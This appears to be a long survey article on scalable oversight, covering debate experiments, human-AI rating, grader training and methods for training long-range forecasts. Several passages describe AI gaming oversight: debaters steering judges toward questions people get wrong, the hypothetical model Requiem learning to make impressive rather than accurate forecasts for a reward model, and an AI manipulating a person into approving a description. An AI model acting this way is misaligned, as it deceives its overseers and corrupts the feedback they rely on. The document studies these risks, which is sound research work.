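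Chen and colleagues would prefer to use a single AI with no opponent. A 1992 result shows that one powerful but untrusted machine can convince a weak judge of the answer to any question in PSPACE. But the result applies only to calculations with an exact mathematical description, and nobody has one for human judgement. No method can replace the opponent in every case, because if a conclusion depends on every human answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

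Chen and colleagues prove that a single AI is enough when the conclusion would survive a small share of wrong answers. Suppose the conclusion holds if no more than 5% of the human judgements the AI reports are false. The judge can ask people about 60 of those judgements, chosen at random. If more than 5% were false, this check would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. A separate proof covers how the AI combined the answers. This tolerance for wrong answers resembles stability in prover-estimator debate, so an opponent is most valuable for arguments that lack it.

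### When people are wrong in the same way

None of this helps if the director is sincerely mistaken. Irving and colleagues discuss *belief bias*, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the director believes, Bob's reply may rest on facts that both AIs accept but the director doesn't. A majority vote of several judges won't help if they all believe the same falsehood.

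Mistaken verdicts can also do disproportionate harm in training. In Lechner and colleagues' theory, cooperating debaters make at most $d$ mistakes on some problems when the judge is perfect, but a number proportional to $d\times k$ when the judge gets $k$ rounds wrong. With $d=10$ and $k=1{,}000$, that is on the order of 10,000 mistakes. A comparable problem in ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown the answers, would produce little more than 1,000.

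*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to tolerate some shared errors. It assumes that people answer at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Bob, may then replace the human answers to up to that fraction of the questions. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater, Alice, can win only if she has an argument that survives any replacements Bob chooses.

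The fraction of questions that people get wrong depends on which questions they are asked. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but AIs trained to win debates could steer towards strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. Developers can see which questions the trained debaters end up asking, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of those correctly.

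Wei Dai raised a related worry that Bob might be able to replace every answer that bears on one subject, since questions about any one subject are a tiny fraction of all possible questions. At the hospital, that could mean every judgement about patient-records systems. Dai also asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ when there are no correct answers to compare with. Irving answered that larger teams of experts with more time can sometimes provide better answers. Otherwise, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the AI stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. That would show how much human error they can allow for while the AI remains useful, but not how often people are wrong.

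## What have experiments on assisted judgement found?

To find out whether a debate helps the hospital director, somebody has to check the director's verdicts against the correct answers. Nobody knows those answers for the questions where help matters most, so researchers experiment on questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't.

Ajeya Cotra proposed one such design, *sandwiching*, in 2021. A non-expert uses the method under test to supervise an AI, and researchers compare the results with an expert's answers. If the method helps the non-expert match the expert, it may also let an expert supervise an AI that knows more than any person, but the experiment doesn't test that extrapolation.

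In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk, Julian Michael describes an easy way to create an expert. One person reads a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and another doesn't. The second person then judges a debate about the story, in which the debaters can show certified quotations from the text.

The baseline for these results is *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from only one AI. Researchers assign that AI an answer to argue for, which is right half the time. Michael treats consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF, where no opponent points out an answer's flaws to the rater.

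Comparing debate with consultancy can make debate look better than it is. In one study the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If it did so whether or not the consultant was right, and the consultant was assigned the correct answer half the time, the judge's accuracy would be $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1=50\%$. In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses its own answer. If it chose correctly 80% of the time, the same judge would be right in $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=74\%$ of cases. A debate that left the judge 70% accurate would therefore beat assigned consultancy by 20 percentage points but lose to open consultancy by 4.

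### Early debates and hidden stories

Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that neither one nor two turns of debate helped people answer hard reading questions. But in 2023, Michael and colleagues hired half of New York University's debate team and found that judges who hadn't read the stories did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. The judges' confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right after debate.

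In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and found that the judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Stronger consultants made the judge less accurate, but this judge accepted nearly every argument it was given. Arnesen and colleagues then trained a better-calibrated judge, trained a Llama model to debate, and again found that the judge became more accurate as the debaters improved.

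Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, and found smaller gains. One likely reason is that their judges often had all the relevant material in front of them. When the judge can't see the story, a debater can win by quoting the sentence that settles the question, so debate may have helped mainly by finding evidence. Any AI that found the right page would help a director who hasn't opened the 400-page plan, but a director who has read the page and still can't tell whether the database design will work needs a different kind of help.

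These experiments measured how accurate the judges' verdicts were. Arnesen and colleagues did train their debaters, but they trained them to win debates and then also measured the judge's accuracy. Michael points out that the eventual aim is to train an AI that gives more accurate answers, and that better verdicts are only a step towards it.

### What a critic adds when nothing is hidden

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate could supply the labels for such training. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solves a problem, and another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees. Both then argue their positions for two rounds. A weaker model, the judge, sees the whole problem and the proposer's answer, and labels the answer right or wrong. The comparison condition is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its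 answer without a critic.

The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. Test programs and answer keys showed which solutions were right.

Simple accuracy would have been a poor measure of the labels. If 74 of 100 proposed answers are right, a judge who accepts everything is 74% accurate but never catches a mistake. Elasky and colleagues used a score called F1, which for right answers is

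$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ counts right answers that the judge accepts, $FP$ wrong answers it accepts and $FN$ right answers it rejects. The judge who accepts everything scores $148/174=0.85$. They calculated the same score for spotting wrong answers, where this judge gets 0, and averaged the two. The average, *macro-F1*, is only 0.43.

The table shows, in hundredths, how much debate raised macro-F1 compared with open consultancy. The last column gives the share of reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the answer for itself.

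| Debaters and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate | Judge checks: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
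| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped three of the five judges. Their critics were better than they were at telling right answers from wrong ones, and these judges treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. The other two judges had critics no better than themselves, and they often summarised what the critic said without checking it.

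A judge could benefit from debate even when it was much worse than the debaters at solving problems. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight by itself, but a critic could show it a square in the grid that the proposed rule got wrong. In every pairing, the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, including the two pairings where debate achieved nothing, so that advantage wasn't enough to make debate useful.

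These explanations are tentative because the experiment had only five pairings. In both failures, the critic had no advantage and the judge stopped checking, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The size of the gains also depends on the wording of the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt reduced the first pairing's gain from 14.0 to 7.3.

For the three judges that benefited, debate reduced the share of wrong answers they accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed the share of right answers they rejected. When judgements determine an AI's reward, it is more useful to reduce wrong acceptances than wrong rejections, because accepting bad work teaches the AI to produce more of it, while rejecting good work only withholds a reward.

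Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Without the later speeches, these judges reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. In debate theory, successive turns narrow a large dispute to a point that the judge can check. Here the judge could see the whole problem from the start, which may be why one objection was enough. On the programming tasks, adding a second independent consultant to match debate's extra computation didn't close the gap.

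The debates also revealed that some tests in another programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, didn't match the tasks they were supposed to check. Elasky and colleagues corrected these errors and built a new version of the benchmark.

The researchers did not train an AI on the labels, and they caution that better labels don't guarantee a better policy. A developer who wanted to use debate at the hospital could first test it on finished projects, to see whether the critic spots bad plans more reliably than the judge does and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

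### How far can the overseer fall behind?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger AI. They measure ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A player rated $\Delta$ points below the opponent has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{\Delta/400}},$$

so a player 400 points behind expects about 9% of the available points.

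In Engels and colleagues' model, each player also has a separate rating for the oversight task. This rating stays flat while a player is too weak to do the task, rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once more ability no longer helps. A gap of 400 points in general ability can therefore become a much smaller gap in a particular task. They checked the model on a version of Nim, in which players take objects from piles, and then fitted it to four oversight games.

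They used the results to study *nested oversight*, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the overseer of the next. With an overall gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden identities and lying), 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. All four rates fall further when the system being overseen is stronger.

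Breaking a large gap into small steps makes each step easier but, as in amplification, adds more steps that can fail. Debate did far better than the other games, but it still failed nearly half the time, which makes it a weak basis for trusting the next overseer. The estimates also come from contests between models, so they don't show how a model would change if developers trained it on the overseer's verdicts.

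### People and AI rating together

The judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment were language models. People know different things from language models and make different mistakes, so a person and an AI together might judge better than either alone, which researchers call *complementarity*. But Vaccaro and colleagues found in a 2024 review that teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone.

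Google DeepMind researchers achieved it in *Human AI Complementarity* when checking facts in 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. Their AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They used the share of valid attempts that agreed with the majority as the AI's confidence.

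The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people, recruited online and not chosen for fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority votes were right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the people's votes were 71.3% accurate and the AI was 60.5% accurate. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because people were about 11 points better on only 15% of the sentences.

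The researchers then tried ten ways of helping people with the sentences that were hard for the AI. When people saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. Showing them only search results and quotations worked best, and raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. As the raters gained experience, this advantage faded until the evidence no longer helped them. By then, the kinds of help that steered them towards an answer made them less accurate.

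*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tested a wider range of tasks, including spotting deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. Its 3,957 questions came from eight datasets on which both people and AI make many mistakes. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The groups were right on another 12.7% that Sonnet got wrong, so always choosing the correct answer when the two disagreed would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

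Neither form of help the researchers tried came close to this. In one, an AI offered three possible answers with reasons, in random order, and the person chose. In the other, an AI split the question into parts and asked the person to handle the parts it was unsure about. Accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the three answers, and 64.5% with the split questions.

On questions the AI got wrong, accuracy changed more than these averages show. When Sonnet was wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help but only 20.6% of the time with the three answers. In the experiment that split questions, accuracy fell similarly, from 36.2% to 21.8%, when its AI, Gemini, was wrong. With help, people became more accurate where the AI was right but corrected fewer of its errors. The comparison doesn't prove that the help caused the drop, but a human rating meant to check an AI rating needs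 to be accurate on the questions the AI gets wrong.

The details suggest what went wrong. When the AI's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in a dataset about lying and 16% in one about values, which is worse than chance. In a dataset about cultures, the AI had filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

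The researchers also tried to predict when to believe the person and when to believe the AI. Across 260 combinations of dataset and method, even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below always using whichever of the two was more accurate. The AI's confidence wasn't a good enough guide. Sonnet stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

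People were still worth including because their mistakes overlapped less with either model's mistakes than Sonnet's and Gemini's mistakes overlapped with each other. A developer who replaces the director with a second AI would therefore lose some of the independent information that makes a second opinion useful. Both studies tested the accuracy of ratings without using the combined ratings to train a policy.

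### Training on work that has no answer key

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained models on work that has no objective check. They considered the case where an expert can judge the work but has no time to judge enough of it, and they used a strong AI as the expert. Qwen3-8B learned to write 1,000-word stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as its expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan first experiments for alignment research projects, with Opus 4.5 as its expert.

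In each case, a grader built from the weaker model scored most of the work. If training continued against this grader for a few hundred steps, its scores kept rising while the expert's began to fall. Ye and Benton therefore collected new comments and scores from the expert during training and used them to correct the grader.

For comparison, they also trained each model directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the expert's rating by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 points for research plans. They measured the other methods by the share of this gain that they recovered:

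$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{score reached}-\text{starting score}}{\text{score with full expert training}-\text{starting score}}.$$

| How the grader learned from the expert | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| Better grading instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert ratings | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Retraining on the expert's comments and scores | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

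The 35% of the gain recovered on stories is about 14 of the 39 points. For research plans, giving the grader better instructions worked no better than leaving it unchanged. Retraining the grader worked far better. The expert's written reasons helped, because the policy found the grader's weaknesses sooner when the grader learned only from the expert's scores.

For the hospital, this suggests that the director could write detailed comments on a few hundred memos instead of scoring many thousands. But the experiment shows only how little feedback a grader needs to learn to imitate an expert, and it measures success by the expert's opinion. It doesn't show whether Opus 4.5 judges research plans as an experienced researcher would. Even training on the expert's own scores had to stop eventually, because the model's answers became too alike.

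### Can an AI stand in for expert researchers?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared how models and people in the field judge AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests don't cover. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each question's proposals, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and could change their scores.

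The researchers initially agreed with one another 53% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals with a confident judgement and a gap of at least two points between the scores. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. A model passes a pair if it prefers the same proposal. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with researchers, not whether they were right.

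The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60% of the pairs, and the others scored between about 41% and the high fifties. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so Fable 5's score was barely distinguishable from guessing and the other models' scores were not. One of those other models was Opus 4.5, which served as the expert for Ye and Benton's research plans, although grading a plan for a given project is a different task from choosing between projects.

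Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs written for different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies it agreed on only about four of the 18 pairs written for the same question. Removing the question from the prompt improved the models' results on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

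Showing the models examples of the researchers' choices helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often looked for shortcuts, such as a particular researcher's preferred techniques. An AI trained to predict the director's ratings could learn similar shortcuts, such as favouring a supplier the director has chosen before.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had put in enough effort. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. More effort did help Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest, but its best score was still 17 points below the researchers'. Baig and colleagues think future models could close that gap.

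Research judgement involves more than choosing between proposals. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on another part of it, taste in experiments. An AI might have good taste in experiments and still disagree with researchers about which project is worth starting. *TASTE* can't show who is right when they disagree, but a developer who wants to ground the reward in the researchers' judgement can't yet substitute a model's judgement for theirs.

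### When the answer depends on what the director wants

Each of these experiments checked its results against an answer key, the rules of a game, the agreement of experts or, for Ye and Benton, the opinion of a stronger model. None of these can show how much disruption the hospital's director is willing to accept. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael argues that even a debate that reliably reached the truth wouldn't solve this problem. A hired judge knows only what the director asked for, which may differ from what the director wants. Letting directors judge for themselves doesn't fully solve it either, because they can be wrong about what they want, and different directors care about different arguments.

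Michael proposes an experiment in which an AI helps a person think over their first description of what they want and write a better one. The test would be whether the person, looking back, considers the new description an improvement. An audience member asked how anyone could know that it really was better. Michael agreed that an AI could manipulate someone into saying so, and that researchers would have to work out when to believe the person.

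## How can a long-range forecast be trained before its outcome is known?

In December, developers will be able to score the AI's forecast that every ward will be using the new records system, but they want to train the AI now, eleven months earlier.

### Training on events that have already happened

A language model's training data ends on some date and doesn't cover later events. If that date was a year ago, developers can ask the model to forecast last month's events and score its answer immediately, because the outcomes are already known. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this method *Foresight Learning*.

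Turtel and colleagues froze a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. A separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used later news to determine whether each event had happened. It had no access to the forecasts, so the forecaster couldn't influence its answers. They discarded questions that Gemini couldn't settle with high confidence.

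The forecaster, Qwen3-32B, saw only material from before the cutoff. It reasoned in writing and ended with a probability $p$. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to what happened:

$$y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The model made four forecasts for each question, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the four. The table shows how this works for four invented forecasts of an event whose true chance is 70%. Each number is a forecast's reward minus the group's average.

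| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.92 | +0.88 | −0.38 |
| 50% | 0.00 | +0.41 | +0.12 |
| 70% | +0.33 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| 90% | +0.59 | −1.20 | +0.05 |

Suppose three forecasts give an event a 20%, 70% and 90% chance, and 70% is the right probability. The 90% forecast scores best if the event happens, and the 20% forecast scores best if it doesn't. The right probabilities score best only on average over many forecasts, so this kind of training needs thousands of questions.

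Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 5,120 questions, with cutoffs from July 2024 to January 2025 and outcomes that followed within days or several weeks. They tested it on later questions, including 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. On these, training improved its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. The untrained model had done barely better than answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25. A model seven times larger scored 0.211 without the training, and the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model scored 0.239. Training also reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.22 to 0.10.

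Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes similar training on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where always predicting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the training raised gpt-oss-120b from 38.6 to 45.8, level with the best general models in the comparison. The model gained only 3 points without prepared research and forecasting tools.

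Many developers divide each group's rewards by their spread to keep the updates a similar size, but this can stop the scoring rule from rewarding accurate probabilities. Take an event with a true chance of 90% and two forecasts, 85% and 95%. If the event happens, 95% scores better by 0.11. If it doesn't, 85% scores better by 1.10. The second difference is ten times as large, which roughly makes up for how rarely it occurs. Dividing by the spread makes both differences the same size, so the more common outcome dominates and the AI learns to be overconfident. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to questions with several possible answers, where the distortion can also go in other directions. In its experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the answer the model rated most likely was right.

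On open-ended questions, such as which supplier the hospital will choose, a correct guess made with low confidence earns little under the Brier score. When *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used that score alone as the reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. The final system added a reward for correct answers.

### How far back can a backtest go?

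*Backtesting* means testing a forecaster on past events as if they hadn't happened yet. FutureSearch reports that its backtesting benchmark ranks AI systems much as live questions do. One run costs about $2,000 and avoids waiting months for live questions to resolve.

The hospital's question spans eleven months, so a backtest needs a model whose training data ends at least that long ago. Developers could train a new model on older text, for example a collection that ends in 2022. They would have several years of known outcomes to score it on, but the model would lack any information published since then. A single unexpected event can also affect many long-range questions at once. A thousand forecasts made in 2019 about hospitals in 2020 would mostly test whether the AI foresaw the pandemic.

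The answers can also leak. A web page from 2023 may include text added in 2025, so FutureSearch gives each question its own cutoff and blocks later documents on its servers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* uses only articles published at least a month before the outcome. Neither measure helps if the outcome is already in the model's training data. Economists face this *lookahead bias* when they ask a model to "forecast" growth in a year its training data covers. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev look for the bias by checking how sensitive the forecasts are to changes in the prompt.

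*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* suggests a more ambitious use of backtesting, which is to withhold everything after 2020 from an AI and check whether it forecasts better than people and rediscovers the main research results since then. A critic replied that the AI might be able to distinguish original research from work that people already know how to check. Preventing this would mean restricting its knowledge so heavily that it might be of little use. The same objection applies to forecasts. Good backtest results show that the AI can forecast eleven months ahead, but they may not show what it will do when it can tell that nobody will know the answer for eleven months.

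Developers can at least check live long-range forecasts for contradictions. *OpenForecaster* reports that training on past events made predictions for 2025–2028 more consistent overall, by 15% on one measure and 4% on another. However, the trained model more often gave an event and its opposite chances that didn't add up to 100%. Consistency is also a weak check, because an AI that gives the new system a 70% chance of being ready and a 30% chance of not being ready is consistent even if the true chance of it being ready is 20%.

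### What happens to the slow questions

Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 5,120 questions in 160 batches of 32, updating it after each batch. If each update had to wait eleven months for live questions to resolve, the training would take 147 years. Developers could ask all the questions at once and wait only eleven months, but they would then be correcting forecasts from a model that had learned nothing in the meantime and was probably out of date. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) describes a system that learns from live news questions once the events resolve, which is practical when the wait is short.

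Graders therefore tend to score long-range forecasts as soon as they are made. Redwood Research illustrates the danger with a hypothetical model, Requiem. Its one-month forecasts are better than those of the best human forecasters because training scored them against events. A reward model scored its three-month forecasts immediately, so Requiem learned to make them impressive rather than accurate. Their reasoning is more polished, but the forecasts are worse, even on intermediate points that Requiem should have got right.

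Grading a forecaster's reasoning can help train it before the outcome is known. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, trained a forecaster this way without using any outcomes. A language model graded each stretch of the forecaster's research on how well it searched, weighed sources, reasoned, justified its probabilities and kept records, and gave −1 for serious faults such as invented facts. On 229 questions that later resolved, the forecaster's Brier score improved from 0.192 to 0.151. A second training algorithm with the same grading scheme reached only 0.176.

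Chai and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on outcomes partly because outcomes are a poor guide to reasoning. In 150 forecasting attempts by leading AI systems, attempts with an obvious error picked the right outcome about as often as attempts without one. But that finding also counts against the grader, since the errors it penalises seem to have made little difference to whether the forecast was right. The attempts covered only 30 questions, which is too few to be conclusive. Chai and colleagues know that their marking scheme improved accuracy because the test questions resolved soon afterwards, but nobody knows whether it would do the same for forecasts about events years away.

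### Giving people a guide to the past

A grader who had studied thousands of old projects would be harder to impress, but no grader has time to study that many. In 2020, Christiano proposed a way around this called *learning the prior*, in which people make the forecasts and AI supplies what those people would have learned from the data.

The proposal starts from a problem with training on the past. Suppose every hospital in the records that finished on time introduced its system one ward at a time and bought it from the same supplier. A network could fit the records equally well by learning "this supplier's projects succeed" or "going ward by ward helps". The two rules give different predictions for a hospital that goes ward by ward with a new supplier. The network's structure determines which rule it learns, but Christiano would rather have people decide.

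In the simplest version, an AI searches for a guide $Z$, a few pages of trends, assumptions and estimates. People judge how plausible the guide is. They also forecast past cases one at a time, taking the guide as true. The search looks for

$$Z^*=\arg\max_Z\left[\log \mathrm{Prior}(Z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log f(y\mid x,Z)\right].$$

$D$ is the set of past questions $x$ and their outcomes $y$, and $\mathrm{Prior}(Z)$ is how likely people find the guide $Z$ before seeing any data. The model $f$ predicts the probability a person with the guide would give each outcome, so that people don't have to forecast every case themselves.

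In an invented example with 20 past projects, people give a guide about ward-by-ward introduction a prior of 1 in 100. Using it, they typically assign a probability of 70% to what happened, so its score is $\ln 0.01+20\ln 0.7=-11.7$. Another guide, which ties success to the first letter of the supplier's name, gets a prior of one in a million but happens to fit better, at 80%. It scores $\ln 0.000001+20\ln 0.8=-18.3$ and loses. If the second guide kept up its better fit for about 70 projects, it would rightly overtake the first.

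A third guide could list the 20 results. It fits them perfectly, so its score is the logarithm of its prior. If people treat the list as 20 coin flips, the prior is about one in a million and the score is −13.9, slightly worse than the sensible guide's. If people gave such lists slightly too high a prior, they would end up with a guide that contains no information about the future.

Once the search has found the best guide, people use it to forecast a random sample of new questions. Developers train $f$ on these forecasts to predict what people would forecast for the remaining questions, without waiting for the outcomes in December. People use the guide to apply lessons from the past to the new questions, so $f$ only has to generalize from the sample to other questions in the same pool.

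The forecasts can be only as good as those people make with a few pages of advice. Someone who had spent years working with the records might do better, and so might a network trained on them directly. Christiano proposes letting the guide grow to the size of a library and having people consult it through amplification or debate, but both methods have their own difficulties. Finding the best guide may also be much harder than fitting a network to the data. People would have to assign a prior probability to thousands of connected claims at once, and they are bad at this even for simple claims. A random sample also guarantees quality only on average. One commenter pointed out that a model could give a disastrous answer so rarely that no sample would catch it, and Christiano agreed that this needs a separate solution. The proposal remains a research idea, and a good deal of machine learning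 has to be worked out before anyone could use it for a hospital.

### Forecasting the next forecast

Redwood Research's proposal, published in April 2026, keeps the outcome as the final check but gives the AI a reward every month. It is meant for an AI that could make good long-range forecasts but cares only about rewards it will get soon.

One could offer an AI that discounts later rewards a larger reward for waiting. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) considers this for human forecasters, multiplying a reward that comes after time $t$ by $e^{rt}$ to cancel a discount rate of $r$. The method requires knowing $r$. At 10% a week, a reward 48 weeks away would have to be about 120 times larger, and no multiplier works on an AI that ignores everything after this month.

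*Recursive forecasting* breaks the wait into steps. Redwood Research's example is an election on November 7 that developers ask about from August 7.

| Date | What the AI has to forecast | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | What it will say on September 7 about its October forecast | Its September answer |
| September 7 | What it will say on October 7 about the election | Its October answer |
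| October 7 | Who will win | The result on November 7 |

If $p_t$ is the probability that the AI gives at step $t$, and developers use the Brier score, the rewards are

$$R_t=-(p_t-p_{t+1})^2\quad\text{and, at the last step,}\quad R_n=-(p_n-y)^2.$$

At the hospital, the February forecast would score the January one, the March forecast would score the February one, and so on until December.

Imagine that the AI expects a supplier's report in late January. If the report is good, its February forecast will be 0.7, and if it is bad, 0.3. Both are equally likely. An AI that says 0.5 in January will be 0.2 away either way, for a penalty of 0.04. Saying 0.6 costs 0.01 or 0.09, which averages 0.05, and betting on 0.7 costs 0.08 on average. The best January answer is 0.5, the average of the possible February forecasts. (The squaring matters. If the penalty were just the distance, any answer between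 0.3 and 0.7 would cost 0.2 on average.)

If the February forecasts are accurate, 0.5 is also the true chance of success, so the AI has the same best answer as if developers had scored it in December. The two expected penalties for a January forecast of $p$ are

$$(p-0.5)^2+0.04\quad\text{against the February forecast,}$$
$$(p-0.5)^2+0.25\quad\text{against the December outcome.}$$

The penalty for an error is the same whether an answer is scored against the next forecast or against the outcome. Scoring against the outcome only adds luck, because events after February also affect the score. A developer would need about six times as many questions to tell whether 0.5 is a better answer than 0.6 when scoring against the outcome as when scoring against the next forecast.

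The argument works backwards from the last forecast, which does best by matching the true chance. The forecast before it does best by matching the average of the last, and so on back to January. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether a model reasons well by using the same property, which is that nobody should be able to predict from a rational forecaster's present belief which way that belief will change. If the AI's January forecasts of 0.5 are followed by February forecasts that average 0.6, the January forecasts should have been 0.6.

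A weakness in this reasoning is that the January AI does best by predicting the February forecast, even if that forecast will be wrong. If it knows that in February it will be misled by a glossy report and say 0.8 when the true chance is 0.6, giving the honest answer of 0.6 reduces its reward by 0.04. Redwood Research replies that the February AI has its own reward at stake, so it has a reason to avoid the mistake. This reply holds only if the February AI is as good at spotting the mistake as the January AI.

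### The older method behind the idea

Developers have scored predictions against later predictions for decades. Arthur Samuel's checkers program did so in 1959, and Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, worked out the theory. In one of the paper's examples, a weatherman gives a 50% chance of rain on Saturday on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. The usual approach is to wait for Saturday and correct both forecasts by the result. *Temporal-difference learning* raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's is available. The rule is

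$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\right],$$

where $V(s)$ is the prediction in the present situation, $V(s')$ is the next one, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. For a forecast, $r$ is zero until the end, because nothing has been settled yet, and $\gamma$ is 1, because a later answer counts as much as an earlier one. With $\alpha=0.1$, Monday's 0.50 becomes 0.525.

A later estimate can be a better guide for training a forecast than the final outcome. Sutton illustrates this with a board game. A player reaches an unfamiliar position, which leads to one that the player knows loses 90% of the time, and then happens to win. Learning from the result alone, the player would conclude that the unfamiliar position is a winning one. Comparing it with the next position gives a better estimate, a 10% chance of winning.

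Sutton's temporal-difference learning makes a poor predictor into a good one. With recursive forecasting, Redwood Research instead assumes the AI can already forecast well and wants to give it a reason to do so. Redwood therefore suggests explaining the scheme to the AI, and hopes this will work fairly well even before any training.

### How a small bias grows

The chain can also magnify a preference. Suppose the AI likes optimistic forecasts a little for their own sake, and adds $bp$ to its expected reward when it chooses $p$. Let $m$ be the average of the next forecasts it expects. Apart from a constant, it maximizes

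$$-(p-m)^2+bp.$$

The slope of this is $-2(p-m)+b$, which is zero at

$$p=m+\frac{b}{2}.$$

So the AI overshoots by $b/2$, whatever $m$ is. If $b=0.1$ and the true chance is 0.60, the last of four forecasts is 0.65. The AI making the third forecast accounts for this and adds its own 0.05, giving 0.70. The second forecast is then 0.75 and the first is 0.80. The total bias grows linearly, reaching $nb/2$ after $n$ steps.

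Redwood Research notes that the bias compounds exponentially under the logarithmic score. Over a short chain, it can still be smaller than under the Brier score. The same calculation gives $p-m=bp(1-p)$, so each step multiplies the odds by about $e^b$. With $b=0.1$ again, four steps raise a forecast of 0.60 to 0.69, compared with 0.80 under the Brier score, and a forecast of 0.01 to 0.015, compared with 0.21.

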